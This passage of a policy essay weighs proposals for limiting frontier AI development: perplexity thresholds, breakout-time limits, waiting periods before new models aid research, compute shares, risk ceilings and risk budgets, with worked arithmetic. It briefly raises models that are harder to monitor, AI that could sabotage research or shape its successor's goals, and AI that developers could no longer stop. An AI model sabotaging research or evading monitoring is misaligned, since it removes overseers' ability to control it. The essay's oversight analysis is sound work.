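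Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model scores 0.80 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, its total is 800. An equally good model from a company that divides the same passage into 900 tokens would have the same total but score 0.89 per token. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers could solve this by scoring per character instead, but they would still need a shared test passage that no model had seen. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI measures its scores on its internal source code, so outsiders can't check them.

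Even if scores were perfectly comparable, they wouldn't show where to put the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. The limit is also supposed to be relative to people, but perplexity has no natural human reference point, since an excellent programmer isn't necessarily good at guessing the exact next token.

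#### What OpenAI left open

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the post doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for breaking the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Downes's criticism applies well to the first principle. "Confidence" in safety methods could mean the developer's own confidence, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on speed limits gives a regulator little reason to rely on that. Human abilities are no easier to define. If people count as more capable because they have AI assistants, each new model raises the limit for the next one.

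The second principle could become a real pause threshold. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should test whether developers can still monitor what a model does. Such a test could stop a model that looks safer in other respects. OpenAI found Astra, for example, to be better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. The test would bind developers only if they agreed on a passing score before they knew how their next models would perform.

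### Limits based on breakout time

OpenAI describes limits that could loosen over time. In September 2026, an advocate of an international pause proposed a limit that could also tighten. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country's "breakout time", the time it would need to get a bomb, at a year or more. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, such as models that can improve themselves autonomously or help someone carry out a biological attack.

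The proposal calls for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years. This is meant to ensure the true figure is at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react. The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to forecast.

This measure is much stricter than asking whether a model is dangerous yet. Better models speed up AI research, so the last part of the progress toward a dangerous model can take far less time than the first. For example, a team might need 16 months for the first fifth of that progress, then 8, 4, 2 and 1 months for the remaining fifths.

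| Share of the way completed | Months to dangerous capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 |
| One fifth | 15 |
| Two fifths | 7 |
| Three fifths | 3 |
| Four fifths | 1 |

A model four fifths of the way to the dangerous level may be harmless, but anyone who steals it could reach that level in a month. If the minimum breakout time is 12 months and progress within each fifth is steady, development has to stop a little over a quarter of the way to the dangerous level. If a leaked method then doubles the speed of research, every figure in the right-hand column halves, and the stopping point falls to about 9 percent of the way. The 12-month minimum is fixed, but the capability it permits depends on the evidence.

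The authority that oversees the pause would adjust the threshold. It could also limit how many chips anyone may hold, since a team with fewer chips progresses more slowly. For the same breakout time, it might allow a stronger model if teams are limited to N chips than if they are limited to 2N.

Lowering the threshold could require companies to delete models they already use. In September, the author thought AI was one to two years from full self-improvement. A minimum breakout time of two to three years would already have required deletion, and the author suggested destroying the weights of GPT-6 and two of Anthropic's strongest models. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue that the breakout time is longer. Deletion also wouldn't remove copies held outside the companies.

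The estimate is hard to check because the only direct test is to let a team try. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project work closely together and still differ by three years about when AI will fully automate software engineering. An authority could reduce disputes by publishing in advance its forecasting method and the events that would require a new estimate, such as a leaked algorithm or a powerful open model. Otherwise each new estimate would amount to a discretionary revision.

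### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits what a developer may do with a new model, regardless of how capable the model is. It is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

Amodei wants the law to set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days initially, during which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to help improve future frontier models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially at its discretion. This makes the rule easy to tighten without giving the agency the same freedom to shorten the wait.

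Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to each new model that advances the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the model can still do safety and security work during the wait, and Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, and Anthropic decides whether it does.

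#### How much time a wait buys

Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research k times as fast, a wait of d days delays progress by

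d × (1 − 1/k).

With k = 1.5, researchers lose a third of the waiting time.

| Waiting period | Delay over six generations if all progress stops | Delay if the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days |

Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the wait of 60 to 90 days unless its rivals do too. The AI Futures Project's suggestion of nine months implies that even 90 days is short. Whether a wait is long enough also depends on what happens during it. Three months would be plenty for a two-week test, but not for the kind of long laboratory study that Anthropic has supported.

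An advantage of a waiting period is that the same number of days becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If a developer trains a new model every six months, a 90-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research about half the time. If it trains one every month, its researchers always work with a model about three generations old. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly can accept such a rule more easily, because they would expect it to have little effect.

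Developers could easily weaken the rule through its definitions. A developer could improve its models in many small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also classify work that makes models more capable as safety research, or keep adding a little training so that nobody agrees when the waiting period started. The waiting period would also end on schedule even if tests had found something alarming. Amodei's proposals for legislation would address that problem separately, by giving government or licensed testers the power to block internal training.

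### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States start with simple rules and move towards rules that work better but are harder to run. The government would set the requirements, and outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check that they are met. The government would choose between the second and third options in the table.

| Option | What auditors measure | What can change |
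|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether companies use all their computing power to serve customers | The pause ends once a longer-term rule is ready |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for openly published safety research | The shares, in response to capability tests |
| Older models for research | Whether models used in AI research finished training at least nine months ago | The length of the lag, or a cap on capability used instead |
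| Risk ceiling | Estimated existential risk, at most 1% per company per month | The ceiling, partly in response to China |

A temporary pause needs little preparation, but companies could generate training data in advance and use it when the pause ends. Engineers could also keep reducing the computing power that existing models need to run, which would leave more for training later.

**Compute shares.** Rules that reserve a share of compute for safety research have to stop companies from presenting capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish almost all the code and results from this share, so that any capability gains would also help their competitors. The share would start at about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and rise to about 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress. This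 is a sensible trial, but what counts as evidence of safety progress would need to be defined before it started. A constant share also gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the forecasters think time is less useful.

Using older models for research has the opposite pattern, with faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. It also delays when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

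#### The risk ceiling

The forecasters consider a risk ceiling the ideal rule if governments can run it competently. A company that adopted a safer but more expensive way to build AI would lower its assessed risk and so be allowed to do more, whereas it would gain nothing under the other rules. The ceiling would also reward companies for monitoring their models more closely or withdrawing one that had misbehaved.

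Assessors can't observe this risk directly, so several outside bodies would each estimate the risk from a company over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. If three equally weighted assessors put the risk at 0.2, 0.3 and 4 percent a month, the average is 1.5 percent and the company has to slow down. Without the third assessor, the average would be 0.25 percent and the company could continue. The choice of assessors can therefore matter more than the choice of ceiling, and companies would put pressure on them. A government could also use these subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

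The 1 percent figure is an example, and a very permissive one. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is almost 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the event would be far worse than a plane crash.

The forecasters chose 1 percent to match the total risk they think the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, which is about 40 percent in their example. They would tighten the ceiling if China regulated its companies similarly and relax it if China accelerated. This rule would need an upper limit, for the same reason a company's clause about reckless rivals does.

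As with the ceiling that Gan studied, the total risk grows if development takes longer. Three companies that each create a 1 percent risk a month would create a combined risk of 42 percent over the 18 months that development would take at full speed, which is close to the target. But the ceiling would slow development, and over 30 months the combined risk would be 60 percent. If the total risk is what matters, the government has to lower the monthly limit when development takes longer, or limit the total directly.

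### A risk budget

A risk budget sets a limit for a whole period and divides it among stages. Suppose a government accepts a 5 percent chance of catastrophe over five equally large steps in capability. An even split allows 1 percent at each step. Another option is the cubic schedule

total allowed by fraction t of the way = 5% × t³,

which has the same form as some of the alpha-spending functions used in clinical trials.

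| Stage | Even split | Cubic schedule | Cubic total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.28% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.76% | 1.08% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.48% | 2.56% |
| 5 | 1% | 2.44% | 5.00% |

Each figure is the chance, estimated at the start, that the catastrophe happens during that stage, so the figures add up to the total.

A government's risk budget resembles alpha spending in clinical trials only in that the amounts allowed at each stage add up to a total. Researchers who spend alpha are limiting the chance of a false positive, and they save most of it for later partly because early results rest on little data. In the risk budget, the 2.44 percent in the last row is the chance of the catastrophe, and more reliable data at that stage wouldn't make it more acceptable. A schedule that allows most of the danger at the end therefore needs a separate justification.

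#### Where to allow the risk

Greater danger at later stages doesn't by itself justify allowing more risk there, because the right amount also depends on what must be given up to reduce that risk. The AI Futures Project expects the early part of its critical period to carry less risk than the later part, and would set the maximum monthly ceiling above the average for that reason.

Suppose that halving the risk costs the same at every stage. If one stage carries a 2 percent risk and another 0.5 percent, cutting each by a tenth costs the same but removes 0.2 percentage points from the first and only 0.05 from the second. Money is therefore better spent on the larger risk until the two are equal. This makes an even split the cheapest way to meet the total, as long as every stage would exceed its allowance without safeguards. Under the same conditions, the cubic schedule would need about five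 more halvings across the five stages than the even split.

The cubic schedule requires the least total effort only if the effort needed to halve the risk rises from stage to stage in the proportions 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61. Safety work may well get harder as models improve, but a defender of the schedule would have to argue that it gets 61 times harder between the first stage and the last. The calculation also changes if research done for an early stage protects later ones, since early safety work is then worth more.

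#### What happens after a stage without a catastrophe

After completing the first stage safely, the developer could argue that the danger has passed and that it should be allowed another 5 percent risk for the next stage. If it takes a 5 percent risk at each of the five stages, the total risk is about 23 percent.

The argument has some merit, because a decision today can't change a danger that people have already survived. Someone who weighs only future harms and benefits might accept another 5 percent risk. But the government would have foreseen this argument when it set the budget, so accepting it later would be time-inconsistent. To limit the total risk, the government has to count the estimated risk of each completed stage against the budget, even though nothing went wrong. It can still revise the budget if it learns something new about the dangers or the benefits.

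#### Counting the stages

The cubic schedule also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their progress. A developer that is 40 percent of the way along is allowed to have used 0.32 percent in total. If it persuades the government that it is 60 percent of the way along, it is allowed 1.08 percent, more than three times as much.

If nobody knows how many stages there are, the government could start at 2.5 percent and halve the allowance each time, like the error limits discussed earlier for a series of models. This is almost the reverse of the cubic schedule, since it is loosest for the first models and very strict for the most capable ones. It also soon requires more precision than assessors have. If their estimates differ by a factor of ten, they can't reliably distinguish a model that fits an allowance of 0.04 percent from one that needs 0.28 percent.
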